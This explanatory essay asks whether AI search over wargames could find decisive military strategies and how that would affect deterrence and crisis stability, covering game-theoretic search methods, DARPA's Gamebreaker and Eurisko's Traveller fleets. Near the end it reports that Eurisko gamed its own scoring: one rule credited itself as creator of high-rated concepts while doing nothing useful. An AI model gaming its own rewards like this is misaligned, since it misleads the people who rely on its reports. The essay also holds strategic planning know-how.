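# Can AI war-gaming find decisive military strategies, and what would that do to crisis stability?

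## What would it mean to calculate a victory in advance?

A computed victory is a prediction, from a model or simulation of war, that a given plan would win with acceptable losses. Military staffs have long made such predictions by hand, a few plans at a time. AI could let them test thousands, and people who worry about this make two separate claims. The first is that AI could search simulated wars and find starting conditions (the forces, positions, timing, warning and political situation from which a war begins) under which a state wins quickly and with few losses. The second is that the prospect of such a win could make leaders more willing to use force, because they would expect to lose little.

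A search may find no strategy that would work in a real war and still produce a plan that a government believes in.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, lists as an open question what would let AI outdo humans at devising strategy and courses of action (candidate military plans specific enough to compare with one another), and connects the answer to "the possibility of decisive advantage". It also warns that a clearer view of the strategic environment can encourage adventurism by increasing confidence in victory. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a vendor's pitch to the US Department of War, goes much further, describing AI agents that run "millions of physics-based simulations" to pick the courses of action most likely to win. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, announced a more modest project. Its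 staff expect a new wargaming lab to run perhaps hundreds of games within days, with AI players that propose moves and test them in a physics-based simulation. They present this as a way to explore options and stress-test assumptions, and do not promise winning plans.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025; Pruet is on both papers) gives the economic argument for why sheer volume of search would help. Half a dozen mathematicians working on code-breaking might cost a million dollars for each long-shot idea about how to factor large numbers. By the paper's estimate, AI agents can generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At that price, a tiny chance of success per attempt is worth paying for. But the argument requires, as the paper states, that answers be easy to check. Running a factoring algorithm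 shows whether it factors the number. A computer can easily check whether a war plan wins in the simulation, but finding out whether it wins in the world takes a war. So whatever algorithm does the searching, it returns plans that score well in a simulation, and their worth depends on what the simulation represents.

### Wargames, simulations and campaign analyses

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for a *Kriegsspiel*, or war game. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the chief of the Prussian general staff saw the game demonstrated in 1824 and introduced it to the army.

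A wargame is a representation of conflict in which players make decisions that affect what happens next. Official definitions usually assume that the players are people. *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, uses such a definition, and *Wargaming and Combat Modeling for Analysis* (Appleget, 2019) adopts one by the wargame designer Peter Perla that requires "a human player or players". Machines can now be players too, so a definition that covers AI wargaming has to include both people and machines.

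Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a category error to treat wargaming as an optimisation problem, a search for the best response. They see a wargame as a method for studying human judgement under pressure, with much of its value in the debrief, where players explain their decisions. When language models (AI systems trained on text) play, the game yields data about language models. This seems a sound warning against using AI games to forecast what human leaders would do in a crisis. The objection is weaker against using them to search for plans, because a plan that survives the opponent's best reply doesn't require predicting which reply the opponent will choose. But the game must include that best reply, and human players are good at thinking of moves that the designers left out.

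Most wargames are built on a combat model, which is a set of rules or equations that turn forces, positions and decisions into losses and outcomes. A simulation runs such a model forward through time. In a closed-loop simulation, no person intervenes after the start, and scripted rules stand in for commanders. Appleget gives the example of a rule to attack when a force has more than three times the enemy's combat power. A closed-loop simulation can work through 90 days of ground war using rules like this.

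Campaign analysis is a wider method, which *The Case for Campaign Analysis* (Tecott and Halterman, 2021) defines as using a model, together with techniques for managing uncertainty, to answer a question about a military operation. The analyst selects a question, develops a scenario, builds the model, assigns values to its inputs, runs a sensitivity analysis (changing the uncertain inputs to see whether the answer changes) and presents the results. The model may be a page of arithmetic or a large simulation, and the analyst may also draw on wargames.

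Planners might study a landing on a defended island in three ways. A wargame might reveal that the defender's best officers would block the port and leave the beach alone, which nobody on the planning staff had considered. A simulation can estimate how many ships the landing force loses if the defender's missiles open fire at a set range. A campaign analysis can test whether the landing still succeeds if those missiles are twice as accurate as the planners assumed. None of these methods establishes that the landing will work. The British handbook warns that wargames are not reproducible, are a poor source of numbers, and can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. NATO's wargaming handbook likewise advises analysts to evaluate a game's insights by other means.

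According to Appleget, the US Army's analysis centres first used wargames to compare courses of action, then chose one and scripted it into a closed-loop simulation. An AI search combines these steps. The machine proposes a course of action, the simulation scores it, and the cycle repeats without human involvement. This removes one of the limitations listed in the handbook, since a machine can replay the same opening any number of times. According to the handbook, many games with different players and starting conditions also support firmer conclusions than a single game. But repetition gives a steadier estimate of how often the plan wins *in the model*, without reducing model error, the gap between the simulation and reality.

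### When a win counts as decisive

A plan can win battles without winning the war, or win the war without getting the political result. American doctrine, as GAO summarises it, describes tactical, operational and strategic levels of warfare, which are supposed to link actions on the battlefield to national objectives. Success on the battlefield often fails to achieve those objectives. *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the 2003 US invasion of Iraq as an example. US forces overthrew Saddam Hussein quickly, but the "cakewalk" that the Bush administration hoped for did not follow. Echevarria, a former US Army officer and a historian of American strategy, calls planning that stops at winning battles a "way of battle", as opposed to a genuine way of war.

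The distinction matters when calculating a victory because combat models mostly assess the fighting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan has a 90 per cent chance of winning the opening battles, that winning them has an 80 per cent chance of ending organised resistance, and that ending resistance has a 60 per cent chance of producing a lasting settlement. The chance of achieving all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 43 per cent, but a simulation that stops after the opening battles would show a 90 per cent chance of success.

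A decisive strategy, then, is a plan that meets four criteria.

- It achieves the political aim for which the state went to war.
- It does so at low cost, and time counts as a cost, so a victory after four years of fighting does not qualify.
- It does so with high probability.
- All of this remains true when the opponent makes its best reply.

The criteria fit into one expression. Let P(s, r) be the probability that plan s achieves the aim within a given limit on cost and time when the opponent replies with r. The plan is decisive at the level p if

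min over r of P(s, r) ≥ p.

The test is whether the plan still succeeds often enough against the reply that hurts it most. A plan that wins 95 per cent of the time against the reply its planners expected, but only 40 per cent against one they did not, has a score of 40. The limit on cost and the value of p are political choices, so two governments could look at the same output and disagree about whether it describes a decisive strategy.

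A search over scripted simulations is most likely to go wrong on robustness to the best reply. Applied to the attacker, Appleget's three-to-one rule would make the simulated enemy attack only when it has better than three-to-one odds. A search may well find that a thin screen of troops, just strong enough to keep the ratio under three, will hold that enemy in place indefinitely while the main force goes elsewhere. The plan wins every time in the simulation, but a human commander would notice the thin screen and drive through it.

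Whether a strategy is decisive also depends on the starting conditions. A plan may meet all four criteria in a week when the opponent's reserves are far away and its radars are down for repair, then fail the following week. This is one reason to search over starting conditions as well as moves, since an attacker can sometimes wait for the right week. The defender can also change the conditions if it learns which ones matter.

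### Deterrence and crisis stability

States mostly avoid attack by deterrence, which means making an attacker's expected losses exceed its expected gains. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm afterwards, whether or not the attack succeeds, while deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a book review, compares denial with securing a car. A steering lock deters by denial because the thief probably won't get the car, whereas a camera that leads the police to the thief deters by punishment. Between states, missiles that could sink an invasion fleet deter by denial, and nuclear weapons aimed at the attacker's cities deter by punishment.

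*Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) distinguishes denial, which raises the probability that the defender stops the aggression, from punishment, which raises the aggressor's losses. In a rough version of the attacker's calculation, let V be the value of winning, p the attacker's estimate of its chance of winning, and L the losses it expects. If peace is worth zero, attacking looks worthwhile when p × V is greater than L. With V at 100, p at 0.5 and L at 60, the expected gain is only 50, so the attacker is deterred. If a simulation then convinces the attacker that p is 0.9 and L is 30, the expected gain rises to 90 and denial fails, even though the defender's forces haven't changed. Adding 500 in expected losses from retaliation would make attacking a bad choice again. A computed victory therefore threatens denial more directly than punishment, unless the plan is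 also expected to destroy the weapons the defender would use to retaliate.

Crisis stability, a narrower idea, describes a situation in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other will. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) traces the first full account of it to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*. In a later edition (Schelling, 1980), the relevant chapter is titled "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack". For example, if two states park their combat aircraft in the open, each within range of the other, whichever strikes first destroys the other's air force on the ground. Even if neither wants a war, each has a reason to strike first and knows that the other does too. Hardened shelters for the aircraft would remove most of that reason.

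A computed victory can destabilize a crisis by affecting both sides. The state that has it sees a gain in moving first, and a rival that suspects it exists has something new to fear, even if the suspicion is wrong. But Pruet and colleagues observe that a state is less likely to take pre-emptive action if it believes it has time to respond to an AI-based disruption. Estimating how large the first-strike advantage must be before war becomes likely requires a formal model.

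Governments do not always want stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a reassessment of Schelling, points out that the United States pursued both nuclear stability and coercion, although the two often conflicted. A leader who had calculated a victory in advance might first use the calculation to back a threat.

### True or false, believed or not

A computed victory is true, as the term is used here, if the plan would meet the four criteria when carried out. Leaders' decisions depend on whether they believe it would, and that belief can be mistaken.

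| | Leaders believe the prediction | Leaders do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan would work** | Deterrence may fail, and an attack would probably go as predicted | A real opportunity goes unused, perhaps without anyone ever knowing |
| **The plan would not work** | Deterrence may fail, and the attacker enters a long or losing war | The prediction has no effect on the decision |

The dangerous surprise is in the lower left. If leaders believe a false computed victory, it can lead them to start a war just as a true one can, because they can't tell the two apart when they decide. A defender strong enough to win may therefore still fail to deter an attack. Even the war's outcome may not show whether the calculation was right, since a plan with a true 90 per cent chance of success fails one time in ten, and a bad plan sometimes succeeds by luck.

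The Brookings commentary argues that wars often occur when the aggressor develops a theory of rapid and fairly easy victory, frequently around a new technology, and that AI may be especially prone to feed such theories. This is plausible, but its examples are all wars that began. They leave out leaders who had a theory of quick victory and stayed at peace, so they can't show how often such theories lead to war. Evidence from an AI model offers limited support. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, found that a high stated probability of quick victory raised an older OpenAI model's willingness to invade by about 23 points out of 100.

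There are also reasons to expect officials to believe what the machine produces. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, refers to evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand exhausting and uncertain thinking over to AI models. Some defence writers also want militaries to rely more on models. Goldman and Grossman (2026), a strategist at the US National Security Agency and a data scientist at the University of Chicago, urge militaries to race for "analytic superiority", an advantage gained by collecting data, building powerful analytic models and putting them into military systems. Better models could move some predictions from the bottom row of the table to the top, but leaders' trust in them could also grow faster than the models improve.

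Real cases may not fit in a single cell. Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq fell quickly in 2003, as expected, but the expectation of an easy war was wrong. A simulation of the opening campaign could have been right about everything it covered, and that accuracy might have made the prediction of an easy war more believable.

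## How does a machine search a wargame for a winning plan?

A programmer first represents the war as a game. The machine then plays the game many times, changing the plan to raise its score and giving the opponent the same chance to improve. Search methods differ mainly in how they treat the opponent. A search that treats the opponent carelessly can produce a plan that only appears to win, even if every rule in its combat model is correct.

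### Writing the war down

The programmer has to specify the forces on each side, the actions each side may take, what each side can see, and a score for the outcome. The search can't account for anything the programmer leaves out. If no rule allows the defender to blow up a bridge, the search will evaluate every plan as if the bridge were safe.

Raj, McKendrick and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Balanced Wargames*, built a simple game of this kind at Michigan State University and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. An attacker sends aircraft and missiles towards a shoreline protected by air defences. The attacker's plan is a list of seven numbers that set how many aircraft or missiles of each of six types to send and how fast they fly. The defender's plan has fifteen numbers, including how many air-defence weapons of each kind to deploy, how to position them and how many missiles to fire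 in a burst. The simulation advances in steps of a sixtieth of a second and records interceptions, impacts and damage. It scores both sides on the difference between their costs and on the damage to the defenders, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. In each round, the program plays every attacking plan in its pool against every defending plan, then lets attack and defence adapt in turn. With 50 plans on each side, a round would take 2,500 battles.

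Both sides in this game choose their plans before the battle starts. In most wargames commanders can react as the battle unfolds, so a plan has to be a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation they might face. The policy can use only what a commander would know at that moment, and this restriction is much of the reason wargames are hard to solve.

A wargame's scoring needs as much care as its rules. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, warns that rewarding enemy casualties or captured ground risks reproducing old fallacies about attrition. A search that maximises enemy losses will return plans that kill many soldiers, whether or not they advance the political aim.

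### Trying plans and keeping the good ones

A missile may hit or miss, and a patrol may or may not spot a convoy, so one run of a plan shows very little about how often it would win. In Monte Carlo simulation, the program runs the same plan many times with fresh random draws and counts the wins. If the true chance of winning in the model is p, the typical error in the estimated chance after n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a plan with a true chance of 0.55, that is about 5 percentage points after 100 runs and half a point after 10,000.

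Monte Carlo simulation only scores plans, so improving them takes another method, such as an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm keeps the plans that score best, makes copies with small random changes, combines parts of different plans, and scores the results again. *Evolving behaviour trees for discovery of novel combat strategy* (Masek et al., 2019) applied this method to behaviour trees, which are branching sets of conditional instructions for simulated units. The units on a weak blue side learned to use a chokepoint in the terrain to defeat a stronger red side. This tactic might fail if red can learn to avoid the chokepoint.

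Tree search builds a plan move by move, following each possible action to the opponent's possible replies, then to the replies to those. With 30 options at each step, ten steps produce about 590 trillion lines of play, so no program can follow them all. Monte Carlo tree search spends its effort on the promising ones. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly takes the action with the highest value of

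Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the action's average result so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the position, and c sets how much to favour neglected actions. On reaching a position it hasn't seen before, the program plays the game out quickly or estimates the result with a neural network. It then updates the averages along the path it took. After enough repetitions, most of the visits go to the strongest line of play.

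In its basic form, this method requires the program to know the position, as a chess player does. Commanders in a war usually don't know it, and that changes the best plan.

### An attack from the north or the south

Suppose an attacker can go north or south and a defender can guard only one of them. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The attacker's chance of success is:

| | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
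|---|---|---|
| **Attacker goes north** | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Attacker goes south** | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If the attacker always goes north, a defender who works this out will guard the north and cut the attacker's chance of success to 0.2. Always going south gives 0.3 by the same reasoning. The attacker can do better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing between plans at random with set probabilities.

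Let x be the probability of going north. Against a northern guard, the attack succeeds with probability

0.2x + 0.8(1 − x) = 0.8 − 0.6x.

Against a southern guard, it succeeds with probability

0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.6x.

Going north more often lowers the attacker's chance of success if the defender is in the north and raises it otherwise. The attacker's worst case is therefore best when the two chances are equal. If x is the probability of going north, setting 0.8 − 0.6x = 0.3 + 0.6x gives x = 5/12, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.55 wherever the defender stands.

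Now let y be the probability that the defender guards the north. Going north gives the attacker 0.9 − 0.7y, and going south gives 0.3 + 0.5y. Both equal 0.55 when y = 1/2. The defender can therefore hold the attacker to 0.55, which is also the most the attacker can guarantee. This figure is the equilibrium value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a value exists for every finite two-player zero-sum game, meaning one in which each side's gain is the other's loss.

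A plan to go north scores 0.9 if the planners have correctly predicted that the defender will guard the south, 0.55 against a defender who randomises well, and 0.2 if the plan leaks. A search against a scripted defender who always guards the south would give it 0.9. Under the worst-reply test for a decisive strategy, going north scores 0.2 and the best mixture scores 0.55, so this war has no decisive strategy at any demanding threshold.

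A defender who learns that the attacker goes north 5/12 of the time gains nothing from knowing it, so the attacker has to hide only the final choice, whereas a single fixed plan must itself stay secret. Nextgov's *For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games May Help to Save the Real World* (2020) gives an example from StarCraft, a science-fiction game in which players build and command armies. The "Zerg rush", a mass attack in the opening minutes, used to win games. Now everybody knows about it, and a player who expects it counters it easily and then crushes the attacker, who has spent all their early resources on the charge.

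The same example shows how tree search goes wrong when information is hidden. If the program can see where the guard stands, it always goes the other way. The defender's best choice is then to guard the north, and the program reports a success rate of 0.8. But no real commander could carry out this plan, because it depends on seeing the guard before choosing, and that information accounts for the whole difference between 0.8 and 0.55.

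The 0.55 also measures only success. If the score includes each side's losses, the game is no longer zero-sum, because war can leave both sides worse off. The game may then have several equilibria, and a side that plays its equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed its expected result.

### Letting the opponent improve too

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a policy, usually a neural network, so that actions that led to good results become more likely. In self-play, the opponent is another copy of the policy or an earlier version of it, so the opponent gets stronger as training continues and nobody has to script its moves.

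Simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies. In the example, the attacker learns to go north, the defender learns to guard the north, the attacker switches to the south, the defender follows, and the attacker goes north again. DeepMind (2019), Google's AI laboratory, compared StarCraft, which has no single best strategy, to rock-paper-scissors. A common remedy is to train each new policy against a collection of past and rival policies, so that it can't succeed just by beating the latest opponent.

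Counterfactual regret minimisation deals with the circling more directly. Regret is how much better a player would have done with a different action. If the attacker goes north and meets the guard, the chance of success is 0.2. Going south would have given 0.8, so the regret for not going south is 0.6. The program adds up these regrets over many games and chooses each action in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as zero. In longer games, it weights the regret at each decision point by how likely chance and the opponent would be to bring the game there if the player were trying to reach it, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". The latest strategy may keep swinging, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, in which this attacker goes north 5/12 of the time.

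The double-oracle method starts with a few plans and adds to them. An "oracle" here is a routine that finds the best reply to a given strategy. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes the procedure for attackers and defenders of a computer network:

1. Give each side a small set of plans.
2. Find the equilibrium of the small game that uses only those plans.
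3. Find each side's best reply to the other's equilibrium strategy, looking through all possible plans.
4. If either reply is new, add it and go back to step 2. If neither is new, stop.

In the north-south game, starting with one plan on each side, the method runs as follows.

| Round | Attacker's plans | Defender's plans | Value of the small game | Attacker's chance against the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
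| 1 | North | Guard north | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | North, south | Guard north | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | North, south | Guard north, guard south | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In round 2, the attacker has found the southern route, but the defender has not yet found the reply. An analyst who stopped there would report a plan with an 80 per cent chance of success, although its true worst case is 30 per cent. The error would come only from stopping the search too early, since the arithmetic is correct and the combat model is perfect.

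In a game this small, one more round fixes the problem. When both oracles find exact best replies, the double-oracle method eventually reaches an equilibrium of the full game. Nobody can compute exact replies in a large wargame, so policy-space response oracles, a version of the method, use reinforcement learning to find good ones. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) uses an approximate oracle for one side, so it calls its end point only an approximate equilibrium. It also notes that such programs usually stop when the value changes by less than a threshold between rounds. A steady value could mean that no better reply exists, or only that the oracle failed to find one. If a planning staff puts most of its computing power into its own side's plans, the error will tend to favour that side.

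Errors in the scores also affect the equilibrium. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) proves that if the largest error in any estimated score is τ, the equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2τ-approximate equilibrium of the true one, meaning that neither side could gain more than 2τ by switching plans. With errors of up to 0.05, a side might still gain as much as 0.10. To use this bound, the analyst must know how large the errors are. More simulation can establish that for random error, but not for model error.

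### Why nobody can solve a realistic wargame exactly

The number of possible combinations of orders grows exponentially with the number of units. A side with 20 units, each of which can receive any of ten orders, has 10²⁰ combinations to choose from in a single turn. *CyGym* (2025), a simulation of cyber defence, has the same problem because a player can act on any subset of the devices on a network, and 50 devices have about a quadrillion subsets. Reinforcement learning was difficult to apply directly to so many choices, so the program builds up a good combination piece by piece.

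Hidden information makes the search even harder, because a complete plan has to cover everything a commander might learn. Suppose ten yes-or-no reports will arrive before the commander decides whether to attack or wait. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of reports. A plan has to choose between attacking and waiting for each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or roughly 10³⁰⁸, possible plans. Regret minimisation avoids listing these plans by treating the 1,024 decision points separately, but a realistic game has too many decision points even for this method.

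*Using an Evolutionary Algorithm to Anticipate Military Technological Surprises* (Rowe and Skalnes, US Naval Postgraduate School, 2019) explains how Libratus, a program that beat four professional poker players in 2017, coped with this. Two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Libratus's designers created a simplified version, called an abstraction, with about 10¹² decision points by treating bets of $100 and $101 as the same bet and similar hands as the same hand. Libratus worked out a rough strategy for the simplified game beforehand. During play, it solved a more detailed version of the rest of the hand. The paper says poker "is now considered to be solved", which is too strong for this form of the game because Libratus found a very good approximation rather than an exact solution.

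They also argue that the same techniques could help plan military missions. The program would produce the enemy's best strategy and a reply to it, so planners would no longer have to guess what the enemy will do. This requires, they say, that someone can put the real situation into a form the program can use. That is easier for poker, which has fixed rules and a known deck, than for a military operation. A military abstraction might merge neighbouring areas of the map into one. If a river has a single ford and the abstraction merges the ford with the banks on either side, the plan may send a brigade across where nobody can cross.

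Hidden information also makes it hard to solve one part of a war by itself. The best move in a chess position doesn't depend on what would have happened in other positions, but the best plan for the north in the north-south game depends on the south. If a southern attack's chance of success against a southern guard rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the attacker should go north only 3/10 of the time instead of 5/12, although nothing in the north has changed. A staff that studies only the northern attack can't work out how often to make it, however detailed its model of the north.

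An equilibrium also depends on the odds the analyst gives to hidden facts. For example, the analyst might put the chance that the defender has a concealed reserve at 10 per cent. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) points out that the usual equilibrium offers no guarantee if those odds are wrong, which is a serious weakness when the opponent knows the hidden fact or can influence it. The defender in this example knows whether the reserve exists and may have spent years hiding it.

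Approximation can still work. *Contested Route Planning* (2025) studies a game in which one side plans military routes and the other tries to cut them. Both sides have exponentially many options, but equilibria on real road networks often use only a few of them. A double-oracle search can sometimes find those few without listing the rest. Computing time is still a constraint. If each side has 50 plans and each pairing needs 1,000 runs, that makes 2.5 million simulated battles. At a minute each, they would take one computer almost five years, or about 1,700 computers one day. Analysts therefore prefer fast simulations, which are usually fast because they leave things out.

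### Plans that language models draft

Another way to narrow the search is to have a language model suggest starting plans. COA-GPT, an early example, takes a mission as text or images, combines it with military doctrine, and returns candidate courses of action within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). It used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. Randomly mutating a list of numbers produces mostly nonsensical plans, so starting the search from sensible ones could save a lot of computing.

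A plausible draft still needs testing, and *IFPV* (2026) does this by running each draft against a simulated adversary. The adversary takes countermeasures as the plan unfolds, and the simulation represents movement, weapon ranges, chance hits, suppression and damage. The search then follows the same loop as the other methods, except that a language model drafts the plans in place of random mutation.

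The model could also play the defender and suggest ways to defeat the plan. In double-oracle terms it would be an approximate oracle, with the weakness shown in round 2 of the table. If it draws mainly on published doctrine, it may miss an unusual reply, which would leave the plan's score too high. The written plan also has to be translated into orders that the simulation accepts. "Seize the port quickly" could become several quite different sets of unit movements, and the score applies only to the set the program ran.

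### Searching for a favourable war

The methods so far take the starting conditions as given and look for a plan. A search can also vary the starting conditions and look for a war that one side would win. If c stands for the starting conditions, the value of the war to the attacker is

V(c) = max over s of min over r of P(s, r | c),

where s is the attacker's strategy, mixed or not, r is the opponent's reply and P is the chance of success. A search over plans holds c fixed and looks for the best s. A search over starting conditions looks for a c that makes V(c) high, and this is much more expensive because each new c is a new game to solve.

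In the north-south example, suppose the northern radars are down for repair, and an attack from the north succeeds with probability 0.85 even against a northern guard. Going north is then better than going south wherever the defender stands, so the attacker has no reason to randomise, and the value rises from 0.55 to 0.85. A leak now does the attacker little harm, since a defender who knows the plan can only reduce its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.85. Searching over starting conditions in effect means looking for weeks like this, when one plan is the best choice against every defence and still likely to succeed if it leaks.

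Video-game designers have done most of the public work on this kind of search, usually to make games fairer. *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a program that edits a map before others play on it, swapping tiles until two players foraging for food and water have more equal chances. *Where Does Balance Break?* (2026) runs repeated simulations of a duel at each point on a grid of attack power and speed to map a character's win rate. The line between balanced and unbalanced settings is curved and fragile, and changing one setting at a time can miss it. For a military planner, a favourable starting point near such a line would be risky, because a small error in estimating the enemy's strength could put the real war on the other side.

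DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, took up the idea in 2020 with a programme called Gamebreaker. DARPA defined a game's balance by how wins and losses divide between two equally skilled players. The game is balanced if each player wins about half the time, and unbalanced if its setup makes one win far more often. *ELF* (2017), a research platform for strategy games, gives a simple example. When the same AI played both sides of its small war game, one side won 50.0 per cent of the time, give or take 3 points.

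DARPA's Gamebreaker programme sought ways to unbalance games, whereas commercial designers want balance because it makes games more entertaining. In DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020), the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Dan Javorsek, hoped that the methods could "create imbalance in DoD simulated war games used to train warfighters". In its call for proposals, *Gamebreaker*, DARPA asked researchers to derive an equation for a game's balance and then recommend the smallest changes that would upset it. It offered each team up to $1 million over 18 months. The government would also supply its own changes, so that teams had to predict the effects of changes they hadn't chosen. Each of the nine teams picked two games, to test whether a method that worked on one would work on another.

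| Team | Games |
|---|---|
| Aurora Flight Sciences, with MIT | StarCraft II; Google Research Football |
| BAE, with UC Santa Barbara and AIMdyn | StarCraft II; AFRL Strategem Wargame |
| Blue Wave AI Labs | SpringRTS: 1944; OpenRA |
| EpiSci | miniRTS; StarCraft II |
| Heron Systems | DeepRTS; StarCraft II |
| Lockheed Martin, with Cycorp | Multi-agent Particle Environment; SpringRTS: 1944 |
| Northrop Grumman, with Hazardous Software and Matrix Games | Command: Modern Operations; TORCS |
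| Purdue University | microRTS; StarCraft II |
| Radiance Technologies, with BreakAway Games | FreeCiv; Zero-K |

The BAE team's paper *Game Balancing using Koopman-based Learning* (Avila, Fonoberova and colleagues, 2021) studied a small StarCraft II battle between marines and alien "roaches". The team varied the health and attack strength of both sides by up to 50 per cent, tried 601 combinations and recorded ten battles for each. They used the recordings to fit a model that predicts how a battle develops, then used the model to find settings that keep the two sides' remaining health as equal as possible. The marines' attack strength mattered most, which fits human players' well-known tactic of upgrading it early.

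This search looked for settings that would balance a battle. In one case it cut the marines' attack strength from 7 to 4.39 and the roaches' from 21 to 17.23. The battles became very close, lasting 65 steps on average instead of 14.5 and leaving the marines with about 2 per cent of their health and the roaches with 16. The marines had won all ten battles under the original settings and now won two, but the win rate alone is misleading. The game is deterministic, so the same starting position always produces the same winner, and eight of the ten positions slightly favoured the roaches. In principle, the same model could also look for settings that make a battle as one-sided as possible.

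A harder problem for military use is that the same pre-trained AI players fought every battle. Avila and colleagues assume that these players stay about equally skilled across settings, but an AI trained with strong marines may play badly with weak ones, in which case some of the measured change comes from poor play. In terms of V(c), they change c without finding the best s and r for each new case. This saves an enormous amount of computing, but it can make a starting condition look decisive just because the losing side hasn't learned to cope with it.

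The Purdue team worked with microRTS, a simplified strategy game. In *Mission Engineering and Design using Real-Time Strategy Games*, Mall, Dachowicz and colleagues (2021) had identical AI players start from unequal positions and trained a neural network to predict the winner. They then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and tested three changes to a balanced game. An earlier presentation, *Understanding Game Balance in Mosaic Warfare with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (DeLaurentis, Raz and colleagues, 2020), gives examples of such changes. One player's horizontal position and the other's units and health were important for predicting the winner, so the team moved the first player's units towards the enemy base and removed some of the enemy's health. An army can be expected to do better against a weakened enemy, but the procedure is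 useful because a feature that predicts victory doesn't necessarily cause it. Changing the feature and replaying the game can test whether it does.

Northrop Grumman's entry was based on a more realistic game, Command: Modern Operations, which simulates air and naval combat in detail. According to Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair*, the company planned to search the game for "broken states", situations that give one player an unexpected advantage. Users can replace the game's public estimates of missile speeds and sensor ranges with more accurate figures, including undisclosed ones. DARPA now lists Gamebreaker as complete, but its page on the program gives no results.

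## What have AI systems achieved in wargames so far?

AI programs have beaten the best human players at many games of conflict, including games in which each side hides its forces. There is less evidence of such success in settings closer to real war. Public accounts of the systems that armed forces are now building mostly describe how quickly the systems produce plans, with little information on whether those plans beat a good opponent.

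### A winning fleet for an imaginary navy

In July 1981, players of the science-fiction game Traveller met in San Mateo, California, for a tournament in which each player designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford University who had never played the game before, won with a fleet designed by his program Eurisko.

According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), Lenat gave the program descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, such as agility, damage and the beam laser, each with a number for its worth. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them, then adjusted both the designs and the numbers. For example, energy guns started with a worth of 500, which fell to 100 after the battles showed how cheaply ships could be armoured against them. The program ran about 10,000 battles over several weeks. Lenat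 read the results each morning and removed mistakes. He later gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent.

Most of the human players had built about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first battle, the opponent destroyed 50 of these ships and lost 19 of its 20. Eurisko lost more ships, but they were cheap. Assuming each side spent its whole budget evenly across its ships, Eurisko lost about 52 per cent of its fleet's value and the opponent lost 95 per cent. Most opponents surrendered within minutes.

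The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that almost nothing could hit. The idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat had survived round after round. Eurisko then designed another ship solely to destroy enemy lifeboats, in case an opponent had thought of the same trick.

As a decisive strategy, the fleet had a high chance of winning but suffered heavy losses. It lost half its ships in its first battle, which a real navy would consider a serious loss, though the tournament's scoring ignored the crews. The opponents had also never seen anything like it, so the result is weak evidence of how the fleet would have done against players who had prepared for it.

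For 1982, the organisers changed the rules significantly and published the final version only about a week before play. Lenat won again, because Eurisko's general design principles carried over to the new rules. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped entering.

A draft of rule changes from that period, Housman's *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), suggests that the original rules favoured tough ships, whoever designed them. Housman wrote that, to many people's surprise, "Rocks" had been winning the tournaments and the sleek, wedge-shaped "Star Destroyers" had not. Some games had run for more than 400 turns without a result. Eurisko found the designs that the rules favoured, and did so faster and more thoroughly than people had. A search over a combat model likewise finds the strategies that the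 model favours, including those that succeed only because of the model's errors.

Eurisko once exploited its own scoring too. The program rated its rules of thumb as well as its ships, and Lenat noticed that one new rule's rating kept climbing. The rule was finding the highest-rated concepts and entering its own name as their creator, without doing anything useful.

### Games in which players hide their forces

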